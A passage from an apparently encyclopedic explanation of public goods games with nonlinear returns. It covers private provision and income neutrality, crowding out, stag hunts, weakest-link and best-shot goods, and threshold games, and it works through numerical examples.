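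Concave returns ease the dilemma but do not solve it. If the first contributor gets back more than they put in, not contributing is no longer a dominant strategy, and a group that provides nothing is not in equilibrium, because someone would gain by starting. The contributions that follow do not depend on trust, repeated dealings or the threat of punishment. Under linear returns with the same average, the five players would provide nothing.

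But the group can still miss most of the payoff available to it. In the five-player example with a fixed contribution, two contributors produce a total payoff of 68 out of a possible 96, or 71 per cent. In the square-root example, the equilibrium total payoff is (2n − 1)a² and the maximum is n²a², so five players obtain only 36 per cent. The cause is the same as in the linear game. A third contribution in the concave row would cost 6 and bring the group 25, but the contributor would receive only 5 of that. Concave returns also do not equalise the burden, because identical players can end up with different payoffs.

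### Who gives when incomes differ

In the square-root example, a player's income doesn't affect how much they want to give. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, analyze the case where it does, using a model that is now standard in public economics. Each person divides a fixed income between private consumption and gifts to a single public good. People care only about their own consumption and the total amount of the good, not who pays for it. They treat everyone else's gifts as fixed when choosing their own.

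Each dollar contributed buys a dollar's worth of the public good, so production has constant returns. The diminishing returns come from people's preferences. The model assumes that the public good and private consumption are both *normal* goods, meaning that a person with more to spend would want more of each. As the public good becomes more plentiful, people need more private consumption before they are willing to contribute another dollar. This has the same effect as the concave return function in the earlier examples.

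Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Aggregative Public Good Games*, found a simple way to solve the model. For any total Q, let ψ(Q) be the private consumption at which a person is just willing to exchange one more dollar for one more dollar's worth of the public good. A contributor with income m keeps ψ(Q) and gives the rest:

gift = m − ψ(Q), or zero if this is negative.

Cornes and Hartley call this the replacement function, because if that amount disappeared from the total, the person would choose to put exactly that much back. Since ψ rises with Q, each person's gift falls as Q rises, and the sum of everybody's gifts falls too. In equilibrium, that sum must equal Q. Because the sum falls as Q rises, the two can be equal at only one value of Q, so there cannot be more than one equilibrium. There is always at least one, because when Q is the largest amount that any single person would provide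 alone, the gifts add up to at least Q.

Two economists independently told Bergstrom, Blume and Varian that their uniqueness theorem was right but its proof was wrong. The three published a clearer proof in *Uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in private provision of public goods* (1992), and said they preferred to regard the original as "unduly opaque rather than wrong". In *Private-gift equilibria in the private provision of public goods*, Peter Lee U proves uniqueness under weaker assumptions, requiring only that the private good be normal, and extends the argument to concave production. But when the public good has a start-up cost, some of U's examples have several equilibria and some have none.

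For a numerical example, suppose that each person's payoff is private consumption multiplied by the total amount of the public good. Then ψ(Q) = Q, so people give whatever income they have above Q. Let five people have incomes of 100, 90, 90, 40 and 30. If the three richest contribute,

(100 − Q) + (90 − Q) + (90 − Q) = Q,

so Q = 70. They give 30, 20 and 20. The other two have incomes below 70 and give nothing. The efficient total is 175, half of the group's combined income.

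All three contributors keep 70 for themselves, although one of them started out richer. Cornes and Hartley show that, in general, contributors with the same preferences end up equally well off, whatever their incomes. The free-riders in this model are worse off than the contributors because they cannot afford to give, whereas in the five-player game with identical players the free-riders were better off.

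Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) nevertheless refer to the exploitation of the rich by the poor, since the poor get a good that the rich pay for. Moving to an efficient arrangement can therefore leave some people worse off. If two people have incomes of 100 and 10, the richer one voluntarily gives 50, and the poorer one gives nothing and gets a payoff of 10 × 50 = 500. In a Lindahl equilibrium, where each pays in proportion to how much they value an extra unit, both give half their income. The total rises to 55, but the poorer person's payoff falls to 5 × 55 = 275. Buchholz and colleagues find that everyone gains from the change if incomes are not too unequal or if the group is large.

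### Why redistribution can leave the total unchanged

Suppose the government takes 15 from the richest person in the five-person example and gives it to one of the two who have 90, so that their incomes become 85 and 105. Warr (1983), in *The private provision of a public good is independent of the distribution of income*, proved that this has no effect on the public good, even if one of them is more inclined to give than the other. The richest person's gift falls from 30 to 15 and the other's rises from 20 to 35. The total is still 70, and everyone's private consumption is unchanged.

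This is because each contributor can choose among the same outcomes as before. The person who lost 15 of income now receives 15 more of the public good from somebody else, so the sum of their income and other people's contributions, which Cornes and Hartley call full income, has not changed. Their best choice is therefore the same combination of private consumption and public good. Preferences can differ between people, because Warr's proof requires only that each contributor's private consumption depends on prices and the total amount of the public good. Adding up the contributors' budgets then gives an equation that includes their combined income but not their individual incomes.

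This neutrality result requires that everyone whose income changes is already contributing and that nobody loses more than they were giving. If the richest person loses 45 instead of 15, they stop giving, because they would have to give a negative amount to keep consuming 70. The two remaining contributors, with incomes of 135 and 90, raise the total to 75. If the richest person instead loses 20 to the poorest, who spends it all on private consumption, the total falls to 65. Making incomes more equal can therefore reduce the supply of a public good. In *Guest editor's introduction*, Andreoni and Kanbur (2007) list this among the surprises of the 1986 model.

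The opposite transfer, from free-riders to contributors, can benefit everybody, as Cornes and Todd Sandler established and Cornes and Hartley later discussed. Suppose one contributor has an income of 100 and three free-riders have 40 each. The contributor provides 50, which gives each free-rider a payoff of 40 × 50 = 2,000. If each free-rider gives the contributor 1, the total provided rises to 51.5 and each free-rider's payoff rises to 39 × 51.5 = 2,008.5. No free-rider would do this alone, because their payoff would fall to 39 × 50.5, or about 1,970. *In praise of inequality* (de Meza, Itaya and Myles, 1997) goes further and proves that making incomes unequal enough that only the rich contribute can raise social welfare. This result assumes voluntary provision, but a government that can redistribute income can presumably also tax people and buy the good itself.

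### Crowding out

The same reasoning applies when the government buys the good. If it taxes each of the three contributors 15 and spends the 45 on the public good, they cut their gifts from 30, 20 and 20 to 15, 5 and 5. Private gifts fall by 45, so the total is still 70. Economists call this complete crowding out. Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, found that donors to the poor likewise cut their gifts by a dollar for every dollar the government transfers, until private giving reaches zero.

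Governments can still increase the supply of public goods. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996) point out in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?* that crowding out is no longer complete once a tax takes more from someone than that person was giving voluntarily. If the tax in the example is 30 per contributor, the government provides 90, nobody gives privately, and all five people are better off than before. Voluntary gifts usually fall far short of the efficient amount, so a government aiming for that amount would quickly pass the point at which people can offset its taxes by giving less. Andreoni and Bergstrom therefore argue that this limit on crowding out matters in practice.

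Taxing free-riders also has an effect, since they have no gifts to cut. A tax of 10 on each of the two poorest people pays for 20 units. The contributors then give 15 less, so the total rises from 70 to 75. Crowding out is partial, and the people who pay the tax are worse off.

### Objections to neutrality

Neutrality holds only if a unit of the good costs every contributor the same to provide. Suppose one contributor has to spend $2 per unit and another $1. If $2 of income moves from the first to the second, and each changes their giving by that amount, the total rises by one unit. Cornes and Hartley show that the total is still higher after everyone has adjusted to this increase, and that all contributors are better off. Equal costs seem a reasonable assumption for cash gifts to the same charity, unless tax relief makes giving cheaper for some donors, but they are much less plausible for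 countries cutting pollution.

*Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality can fail, even among identical countries, if contributors take account of how their gifts affect the relative prices of private goods. Neutrality can also fail when people donate several kinds of goods, such as food and clothing. *Contributing with private bundles to public goods* (Faias, Guevara-Velázquez and Moreno-García, 2023) gives a counterexample, but also proves that neutrality holds if nobody loses more of any one good than they were donating, which is the original condition applied to each good separately.

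Redistributing income between people who support different public goods can leave the total given to each good unchanged. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review this result by Cornes and Jun-ichi Itaya. Suppose Alice gives to a museum, Carol to a hospital and Bob to both. If Alice loses income to Carol, Alice gives less to the museum, Bob moves some of his money from the hospital to the museum, and Carol makes up the difference at the hospital. Both totals stay the same as long as Bob was giving the hospital enough to cover the amount he moves.

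All of this assumes that people know each other's incomes well enough to predict each other's gifts. *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* drops that assumption and finds that government spending can reduce private giving by exactly the amount spent, by less, or by more. Redistributing the proceeds of a proportional income tax can then raise or lower total giving even if the same people keep contributing.

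The most damaging objection is that people do not seem to give this way. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that the fraction of people who contribute in the model shrinks towards zero as the economy grows, which is hard to reconcile with how common charitable giving is. Bernheim (1986), in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, argued that the model's central assumption, that donors care about their own gifts only for the effect on the total, has untenable implications.

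Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, proposed that people also get satisfaction from the act of giving, which he called a warm glow. A tax-funded contribution is then an imperfect substitute for a person's own gift, so donors cut their gifts by less than the tax and total spending on the good rises. Moving money from someone who gives mainly for the warm glow to someone who cares mainly about the total also raises total spending, because the first person cuts their gifts by less than the second increases theirs.

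One reply is that neutrality may still describe the total reasonably well. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports a laboratory experiment that unexpectedly redistributed income within groups, making it more equal in some and less equal in others. As Warr's theorem predicts, neither change affected the amount of the public good. But individuals adjusted their contributions by less than the theory predicts. If those who lose income cut back too little and those who gain it add too little, the two errors tend to cancel out, and the total can stay the same. If the government instead taxed every contributor to pay for the good, the total would rise, because all of them would cut back too little.

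## Convex returns: everybody or nobody

Under convex returns, each contribution adds more than the one before. Oliver and colleagues give the example of a community centre, which is of no use while residents are still buying the land and putting up the walls. The last few hours of painting and furnishing bring much of the benefit. The private gain from contributing therefore rises with the number of other contributors, whereas under concave returns it falls.

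If players are identical and contributing always costs the same amount, c, the only possible pure equilibria are those in which everybody contributes or nobody does. Suppose an equilibrium had k contributors and some free-riders. None of the contributors would want to drop out, so the kth contribution must add at least c to each player's benefit. But because returns are convex, the next contribution would add even more, so a free-rider would gain by joining.

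Whether these are equilibria depends on the cost. In the convex row of the five-player example, the marginal returns are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so k contributors give every player a benefit of k².

| Cost of contributing | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other contributors needed before joining pays | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | never pays | never pays | never pays |
| Contributors in equilibrium | 5 | 0 or 5 | 0 or 5 | 0 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
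| Efficient number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If the cost is below 1, even the first contributor gains more than the cost, so contributing is dominant. Between 1 and 9, full contribution and no contribution are both equilibria. Above 9, even the fifth contributor loses by contributing, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. Full contribution is still best for the group until the cost reaches 25. At a cost of 20, each player would end up with 5 if all contributed, but any one of them could drop out, saving 20 and losing only 9 in benefit. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so convexity alone is not enough to sustain cooperation.

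### The stag hunt

The two-player version of the middle case is the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them and is worth 10 to each. Either can catch a hare alone, which is worth 4. A hunter who joins the stag hunt gives up the hare, and gains only if the other hunter joins too. *A dynamical view of different solution paradigms in two-person symmetric games* (2015) gives the general ranking as hunting stag together first, hunting hare second, and hunting stag alone last.

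Peña and Nöldeke describe the stag hunt as a game with fear but no greed. A hunter does not want to desert a partner who is hunting the stag, but may fear hunting it alone. They extend the name to games with any number of players if the action is cooperative and the private gain from it changes from negative to positive exactly once as the number of cooperators rises. The only evolutionarily stable outcomes are then that nobody cooperates or everybody does. The definition covers the convex row at costs between 1 and 9. It also covers clubs that become more valuable to their members as they grow and give outsiders nothing, which makes free-riding impossible.

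The stag hunt is also called the assurance game, because players would contribute if they felt sure that the others would. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) traces the idea to David Hume, who saw that such cooperation is rational but depends on trust, and thought it "difficult, and indeed impossible" for a thousand people. The paper also cites the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who considers the stag hunt the best simple model of the social contract.

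Heckathorn (1996) explains that as returns become more sharply convex, a player's two most preferred outcomes change places, which turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into an assurance game. In the linear case of the five-player example, a player gets 20 by free-riding on four contributors and 19 by joining them. In the convex case, free-riding yields only 16, while joining still yields 19.

Slightly increasing returns would not be enough. If the marginal returns were 4.2, 4.6, 5, 5.4 and 5.8, free-riding on four contributors would yield 19.2, and nobody would contribute. Oliver and Marwell omit this condition on the cost in *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* when they summarise Heckathorn's work as showing that accelerating returns create assurance games.

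### Contributions of any size

Letting people choose how much to give doesn't produce a compromise between the extremes. Suppose that n players can each give any amount from 0 to 1 towards a total of G, and that each receives

aG² − own contribution.

If the others give S in total, a player who gives 1 instead of nothing gains

a(S + 1)² − aS² − 1 = a(2S + 1) − 1.

Each additional unit contributed returns more than the one before, so a contributor does best by giving either everything or nothing. If giving half is better than giving nothing, giving everything is better still.

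When the others give nothing, the gain is a − 1, so zero contribution is an equilibrium if a is at most 1. When the others all give 1, S is n − 1, so full contribution is an equilibrium if a(2n − 1) is at least 1. With five players, both are equilibria when a is between 1/9 and 1. The convex row has the same limits, because dividing its payoffs by the cost c gives this game with a = 1/c.

Setting the marginal return equal to the marginal cost, the usual way to find the best contribution, gives the wrong answer here. If a = 1/6, the marginal return, 2aG, equals the marginal cost of 1 when G = 3, for example when all five players give 0.6. Each then receives 0.90, but a player who gave nothing instead would receive 0.96, and one who gave 1 would receive 0.93. For a maximum, the payoff must also curve downwards at that point (the second-order condition). Here its second derivative is 2a, which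 is positive, so the payoff curves upwards and 0.6 is the worst possible choice. A player's best response is to give nothing if the others' total is below 2.5 and everything if it is above.

### The curvature that matters is net of cost

Costs that rise steeply with the size of a contribution can make partial contributions stable again. Suppose the first hour of work takes little effort but each further hour takes more, so that giving g costs g³ instead of g. With five players and a = 0.15, the marginal return is 0.3G and the marginal cost is 3g². Both equal 0.75 when everyone gives 0.5.

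This time 0.5 is each player's best choice. The benefit function is still convex, but marginal cost rises faster than marginal return beyond that point, so a player's benefit minus cost curves downwards around 0.5. This is also the only equilibrium, because the first small contribution costs so little that somebody would always make it. The group still contributes too little, since each player receives 0.81 but would receive 2.75 if all five gave 1.

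If costs rise more gently, zero and full contribution can both remain equilibria. When a = 1/6 and giving g costs g + g²/4, there is also an equilibrium between them in which all five players give 6/7. This middle equilibrium is unstable because if each of the other four gave 0.01 more, a player's best response would be to give 0.08 more, moving the group further away from it.

Costs that fall as more people join have the opposite effect, and can produce a stag hunt even when the benefits are linear. At a hypothetical street party, each stall adds 5 to the enjoyment of each of five neighbours, and the stallholders split the 24 it costs to close the road. The first neighbour to set up a stall would lose 19, the second 7, the third 3 and the fourth 1. The fifth would pay only 4.80 and gain 0.20, so the street has either five stalls or none.

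### Do increasing returns remove the free-rider problem?

Oliver (2004), in *Collective action theory*, a set of lecture notes, states that there is no free-rider problem when returns accelerate, only a problem of start-up costs. The argument for this can be set out in four steps:

1. People free-ride when others have already given so much that another contribution is not worth its cost.
2. Under convex returns, other people's contributions make another contribution worth more.
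3. The last contribution is worth the most, so nobody wants to drop out once everyone contributes.
4. Full contribution therefore needs no coercion or private rewards, and it is also the best outcome for the group.

The first step describes free-riding under concave returns, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma people free-ride no matter how little the others have given. The second step restates the definition of convexity. The third needs a further assumption, that the last contribution is worth at least what it costs the person who makes it. In the convex row, this is false at any cost above 9. If the cost is 10, each player gets 15 when all contribute but could get 16 by dropping out, which is the ordinary incentive to free-ride.

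The assumption can be hard to meet. In the threatened school example, suppose the chance of success rises with the square of the money spent and reaches certainty at $100,000. The last dollar is then worth 40 cents to its giver, compared with 20 cents under linear returns. For it to be worth more than a dollar, the chance would have to rise faster than the fifth power of spending, and raising half the money would then give at most about a 3 per cent chance of success.

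Even if the last contributor gains at least as much as they give up, the *start-up problem* remains. The first contributors get back less than they give, so a group in which nobody contributes is also in equilibrium. Oliver and colleagues remark that nobody free rides in this situation because there is nothing to free ride on. The argument therefore shows that full contribution can be stable, but not that a group will reach it.

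The temptation to free-ride also reappears while a group is building up. In the convex row with a cost of 6, three contributors would get 3 each, which is better than the 0 they get if nobody contributes, but any of them could get 4 by dropping out. Each contributor prefers to stay only when there are at least four. With four, each gets 10 by staying and 9 by dropping out, and the fifth player then wants to join as well. To start cooperating, the group therefore needs four people who can rely on one another. Centola (2013) models how such small local coalitions can start collective action in a large population.

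A single owner has no such difficulty. Oliver and colleagues consider a corporation that owns all 1,000 homes. It would also lose on the first dollars it spent, but it could keep spending until the later dollars more than made up for the loss. If it spent anything, it should spend enough to make the good certain. A group of small contributors facing concave returns stops at the same total as one of its members would when buying alone. But when returns are convex, a lone buyer with enough money may find the whole good worth paying for even though small contributors with the same interest in it never begin.

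Oliver and colleagues also give the example of Jones, who would lose $30,000 if the school closed and could give $10,000 to the campaign. On one of their accelerating curves, his gift would raise the chance of success by 1.56 percentage points, which is worth $468 to him. He would break even only if he stood to lose about $641,000. But if he knew that his gift would prompt others to give the remaining $90,000, he would come out $20,000 ahead by giving.

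Looking ahead in this way can solve the start-up problem completely. If the five players in the convex row decide in turn, seeing all earlier choices, the fifth will contribute if at least three others have. The fourth will therefore contribute if at least two others have, and the third if at least one has. The second will contribute even if the first has not. The first player gets 19 by contributing and 16 by leaving it to the other four, so all five contribute. By contrast, when the five players in the concave row decided in turn, the first three refused.

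This reasoning requires every player to trust that all later players will reach the same conclusion. Oliver and colleagues doubted that even perfectly rational people in a large and varied group would do the calculations, although an organiser may reasonably guess that a good start will attract others. An agreement that takes effect only if everyone signs would achieve the same result with less foresight. Oliver and colleagues also believed that most opportunities for collective action have substantial start-up costs, while most actual contributions go to goods with diminishing returns. This would fit their theory, but they did not report a count of either the opportunities or the contributions.

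### Can a group cooperate too much?

Mutual cooperation is always the best outcome in a two-player stag hunt, but it may not be with three players, as in an example from Peña and Nöldeke.

| Cooperators | Payoff to each cooperator | Payoff to each other player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.1 | – | 3.3 |

The first or second player to cooperate loses 1 by doing so, and the third gains 0.1, so this is a stag hunt. Full cooperation is stable, but a single cooperator would give the group a higher total. Even if all three had to cooperate with the same probability, the best probability would be about 0.35, which gives each an average of 1.15. If full cooperation gave each player 1.2 instead of 1.1, the best common probability would be 1, although a single cooperator would still give the group a higher total.

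The excess is possible because cooperating can lower another player's payoff. When a second player cooperates, the first cooperator's payoff rises from 0 to 1, but the remaining player's falls from 2 to 1. Peña and Nöldeke's working paper still counts the move as cooperative because the other two players' combined payoff does not fall.

In an ordinary public goods game, nobody loses when someone else contributes, and an equilibrium among identical players never has too many contributors. If full contribution is an equilibrium, not even a free-rider would prefer an outcome with fewer contributors, because free-riding on all the other players gives a player no higher payoff than joining them.

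Peña and Nöldeke later replaced the working paper with a journal article, which concludes that cooperative dilemmas cannot have equilibria with too much cooperation. The numbers in the three-player game are still correct, so the article presumably uses a narrower definition of cooperation that excludes that game.

### Weakest links and best shots

When returns are convex in the total contribution, it doesn't matter who gives what. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered public goods whose level depends on how contributions are distributed among people. In a *weakest-link* good, the smallest individual contribution sets the level for everybody. For example, if each household on a low-lying island maintains its own stretch of the sea wall, the water comes in over the lowest stretch. In a *best-shot* good, the largest contribution sets the level, as when several laboratories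 look for the same cure and only the best result is useful.

Weakest-link goods are easily confused with convex returns because some goods have both. If five people can each contribute one unit or nothing, and the good requires all five units, the smallest contribution decides whether they get it, and the returns to the total are convex. But when people can vary how much they contribute, a weakest-link good can have diminishing returns. Suppose each household builds one section of a sea wall. The first foot of height along the whole wall is worth 10 to each household, the second 6, the third 3 and the fourth 1, and each foot costs a household 2. A household gains nothing by building higher than its neighbours, and building lower lets the water in for everyone, including itself. A common height of zero, one, two or three feet is therefore an equilibrium, with payoffs to each household of 0,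 8, 12 and 13 respectively.

*Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) proves this more generally. In a weakest-link group, each member has a contribution level they would choose if everyone else matched it, and any common level up to the lowest of these is an equilibrium. Everyone prefers the higher equilibria, but the group can get stuck at an intermediate level. When identical players have fixed costs and convex returns to total contributions, either everyone contributes or no one does.

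This range of equilibria depends on only the smallest contribution counting. Cornes and Hartley also consider *weaker-link* goods, where small contributions matter most but larger ones can partly make up for them. With ordinary preferences, these goods have only one equilibrium in which the group gets any of the good. As the good becomes more like a true weakest link, this equilibrium approaches one of the many weakest-link equilibria, but generally not the best one. Suppose five people each have an income of 60 and a payoff equal to private consumption times the level of the good. In the best weakest-link equilibrium everyone gives 30, but the weaker-link equilibrium approaches one in which everyone gives only 10.

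Best-shot goods also have increasing returns of a sort, since a contribution is worthless until it exceeds everyone else's. But other people's contributions discourage a player from giving. In equilibrium, only one person contributes, and there may be several people who could be that contributor. Under convex returns to total contributions, a player's next unit is worth more if anyone, including the player, has already given more. With a best-shot good, that increase in value comes from the player's own giving, and with a weakest-link good, it comes from the others' giving.

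Someone who expects to be the only contributor can gain by paying another person to contribute instead. In an example from Cornes and Hartley, two people each have an income of 8 and the same kind of payoff as before, private consumption times the level of the good. If the first person expects to be the contributor, they give 4 and get 4 × 4 = 16, while the second gets 8 × 4 = 32. If the first person instead transfers half their income to the second, the incomes become 4 and 12, and the richer person provides 6 in the only equilibrium. The first person's payoff rises to 4 × 6 = 24, and the second's to 6 × 6 = 36.

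Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* that people would free-ride least when the good was a weakest link and most when it was a best shot. Their experiments, in which players moved one after another, strongly supported both predictions.

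## S-shaped and step returns: partial cooperation above a critical number

In Etosha National Park in Namibia, lionesses hunt in teams. Two attack a group of prey from the sides and drive it towards one or two others lying in wait. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, point out that this takes at least three lionesses, and that four do even better. In a larger pride, a further hunter may add little. Returns of this kind are S-shaped. A group can settle on a mix of contributors and free-riders, as under concave returns, but only if enough members contribute at the start, as under convex returns.

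In the S-shaped row of the five-player example, the marginal returns of 2, 8, 9, 4 and 2 give private gains of −4, +2, +3, −2 and −4 at a cost of 6. Nobody wants to be the only contributor. Once one player contributes, a second gains by joining, and so does a third, but a fourth would lose 2. The pure equilibria therefore have either zero or three contributors. A group with one contributor could move to either equilibrium, because that player would rather stop and each of the other four would rather join.

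When three players contribute, everybody gets a benefit of 19, which leaves the contributors with 13 after contributing 6. It is efficient for all five to contribute, which would give each player 25 − 6 = 19. The two free-riders would then be as well off as before, and the other three would each gain 6. But full contribution is not an equilibrium, because a player who dropped out would save 6 and lose only 2 in benefit.

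| Cost of contributing | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8.5 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors in equilibrium | 5 | 0 or 4 | 0 or 3 | 0 or 3 | 0 |
| Efficient number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Two more patterns, one concave and one convex, are possible when the first and last marginal returns differ, as Archetti (2018) explains in *How to Analyze Models of Nonlinear Public Goods*. Suppose each contribution costs 2. The pattern is concave if the marginal returns are 3, 8, 9, 4 and 1. Only the fifth contribution returns less than it costs, so four players contribute, and the first gains by contributing even if nobody else does. The pattern is convex if the returns are 1, 8, 9, 4 and 3. Only the first contribution returns less than it costs, so either nobody or everybody contributes. In Archetti's model, the concave pattern can occur only if the curve is steepest in its first half, and the convex pattern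 only if it is steepest in its second half.

### The tipping point

If the players cannot agree on who contributes, they may all randomise. Suppose each of the other four contributes with probability x. The expected marginal return is then

2(1 − x)⁴ + 32x(1 − x)³ + 54x²(1 − x)² + 16x³(1 − x) + 2x⁴.

This equals the cost of 6 at two values of x, about 0.24 and 0.60. The lower value is an unstable tipping point, like the mixed equilibrium under convex returns, and the higher is evolutionarily stable, like the one under concave returns. Below 0.24 the contribution rate falls to zero, which is also stable, and above 0.24 it moves towards 0.60. At 0.60 the group has about three contributors on average, but the number varies, and each player's expected payoff is 13.4. If exactly three always contributed, the average payoff would be 15.4.

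Solving such equations gets harder as groups grow, but the signs of the private gains are often enough to determine the pattern. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013) prove in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* that when the private gains are listed in order, the number of mixed equilibria equals the number of sign changes, ignoring zeros, or is smaller by an even number (two equilibria that coincide count as two). Zero contribution is stable if the first sign is negative, and full contribution is stable if the last sign is positive.

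An S-shaped function with two sign changes can have two mixed equilibria or none. In this example, there are none at a cost of 8.5. A third contribution is worth 9, but a player can't be sure that exactly two others will contribute, so the expected marginal return is never more than about 6.8. Three people who know they are the contributors can therefore sustain the good at costs where players who randomise independently would stop contributing.

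Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, argue that biologists have overlooked stable mixtures because they have focused on linear games. Their return function is an S-shaped curve with an adjustable midpoint and steepness, which approaches a straight line at very low steepness and a step at very high steepness. They find that steepness has little effect on the mixed equilibria unless the curve is nearly straight. A step is therefore a reasonable approximation to many public goods, and the linear game is an unusual special case.

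Their claim that such mixtures can sustain cooperation without kinship or repeated dealings seems right. But it better explains how cooperation survives than how it begins, because the start-up problem remains whenever the first contributor gets back less than they put in.

### How a threshold can help

Pacheco and colleagues study a game with a threshold and linear returns above it. Each of N players can contribute to a common pool, which is multiplied by F and shared equally among all N, but only if at least M players contribute. One of their examples is a boat carrying three people, two of whom must row.

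Suppose rowing costs 6 and each rower adds 5 to everyone's benefit (F = 2.5). Without a threshold nobody would row, because 5 is less than 6. If the boat needs at least two rowers to move, the marginal returns become 0, 10 and 5. The second rower now gains 4 and the third would lose 1, so two people rowing while one rides is an equilibrium. The threshold makes cooperation possible even though it only removes the benefit of rowing alone, because the second rower's effort now brings everyone the benefit of both rowers' work, 10 instead of 5.

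If the three randomise, the tipping point is at 0.46 and the stable mixture at 0.88. They exist together only for intermediate values of F, here between 2.25 and 3. Below this range nobody rows. Above it, each contribution beyond the threshold returns more to the contributor than they put in, so full contribution replaces the stable mixture, but the tipping point remains. Pacheco and colleagues prove that the same three cases arise in groups of any size with a threshold above one and below N.

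These results assume that groups form at random from a very large population. In a small one, the stable mixture can disappear. In the extreme case where the whole population is a single group, free-riders always do better than contributors, so contributions tend to die out if people copy whoever is doing better. Pacheco and colleagues find that the tipping point and the mixture appear together only once the population exceeds a critical size.

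The pattern also holds when people choose how much to give and interact only with their neighbours. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations*, place individuals on a network and let their offspring inherit slightly altered contribution levels. Each group has n members and an S-shaped return function that is steepest when total contributions equal T. Contributions tend to rise wherever the marginal return exceeds nc/(n + 2), where c is the cost per unit contributed. This threshold is a little below c, presumably because offspring settle near their parents, so generous individuals often have generous neighbours.

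The position of the steep part, T, then decides the outcome. In one example, each member of a group of five gives between 0 and 1, the maximum benefit is ten times the cost of one unit, and the steepness is the value Luo and colleagues use in their illustration. Their formulas imply a single stable level of giving if T is below about 0.84. If T is between 0.84 and 4.16, there is a stable level with a tipping point below it. If T is above 4.16, there is only a tipping point, and contributions go to zero or to the maximum.

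### Step returns and pivotal players

The step is the limiting case of an S-shaped curve, and Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) analysed it in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*. If the group needs t contributors, a player is *pivotal* when exactly t − 1 others contribute. With fewer, the good is not provided even if the player contributes, and with more, it is provided anyway.

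In the step row of the example, the good is worth 25 to each player, a contribution costs 6 and the threshold is three. Exactly three contributors is an equilibrium. Each of them is pivotal, since dropping out would save 6 but lose 25, and a fourth contributor would pay 6 for nothing. Zero contributors is also an equilibrium, because a lone contributor achieves nothing. One contributor is not an equilibrium, since that player would rather keep the 6. Two is not one either, since any of the other three players would gain 19 by joining.

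Three is also the efficient number of contributors, and Palfrey and Rosenthal found that the efficient number is always an equilibrium in this game. A pivotal contributor who withdrew would lose the whole good, so each has reason to contribute as long as the good is worth more than the contribution. This prevents the usual underprovision, but the players still have to get started and settle who contributes.

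Randomising players have a harder time, because none of them can be sure of being pivotal. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, write the probability of being pivotal as

C(n − 1, t − 1) × xᵗ⁻¹ × (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵗ,

where C(n − 1, t − 1) is the number of ways to choose t − 1 of the other n − 1 players. Contributing pays if this probability is greater than the cost divided by the value of the good, which here is 6/25, or 24 per cent. For a threshold of three the formula becomes 6x²(1 − x)², which equals 24 per cent when x is 0.28 or 0.72. The next table gives the results for every possible threshold.

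| Threshold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors in pure equilibrium | 1 | 0 or 2 | 0 or 3 | 0 or 4 | 0 or 5 |
| Tipping point | none | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Stable contribution rate above it | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Chance of getting the good at that rate | 83% | 82% | 87% | 95% | 100% |

The concave and convex cases are at the two ends of the table. A threshold of one gives the concave case, the volunteer's dilemma, with marginal returns of 25, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and a threshold of five gives the convex case, an assurance game, with marginal returns of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 25. Only the thresholds in between combine a tipping point with lasting free-riding.

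A higher threshold makes cooperation harder to start but more reliable once it is established. When everyone must contribute, nobody can rely on the others to provide the good alone. With a threshold of three, the stable mixture averages 3.6 contributors but still falls short 13 per cent of the time.

The stable mixture can also collapse suddenly. Archetti and Scheuring give the case of three players who need two contributors. If the good is worth b and a contribution costs c, the two mixed equilibria are at

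x = ½ ± ½√(1 − 2c/b).

When c is 40 per cent of b, the tipping point is again 0.28 and the stable point 0.72. As the cost rises towards half of b, the two points move together until they meet at 0.5, and above that cost nobody contributes. Lowering the cost back to 40 per cent does not restore contributions, because the group is now at zero, below the tipping point.

Palfrey and Rosenthal also considered a version in which contributors get their money back if the group falls short. Every pure equilibrium of the game without refunds remains an equilibrium, and there are some new ones. With a threshold of three, for example, it is now an equilibrium for exactly one player to contribute. That player gets a refund and so pays nothing, and a second contribution would still leave the group short.

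Refunds matter more when players randomise. A player who contributes when too few others do now loses nothing, so each player weighs only the chance of being pivotal, and gaining 19, against the chance of being redundant, and losing 6. In the example, the stable rate rises slightly, from 0.72 to 0.74, in line with Palfrey and Rosenthal's finding that refunds raise the expected number of contributors. The tipping point disappears, because a player gains on average by contributing whenever the others contribute with any probability between zero and 0.74.

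### When nobody knows the threshold

People often do not know how many contributions are needed to provide a public good. In *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, McBride (2004) gives the examples of residents who do not know how many requests will persuade City Hall to install a traffic signal, and plotters who do not know how large a faction they need for a coup.

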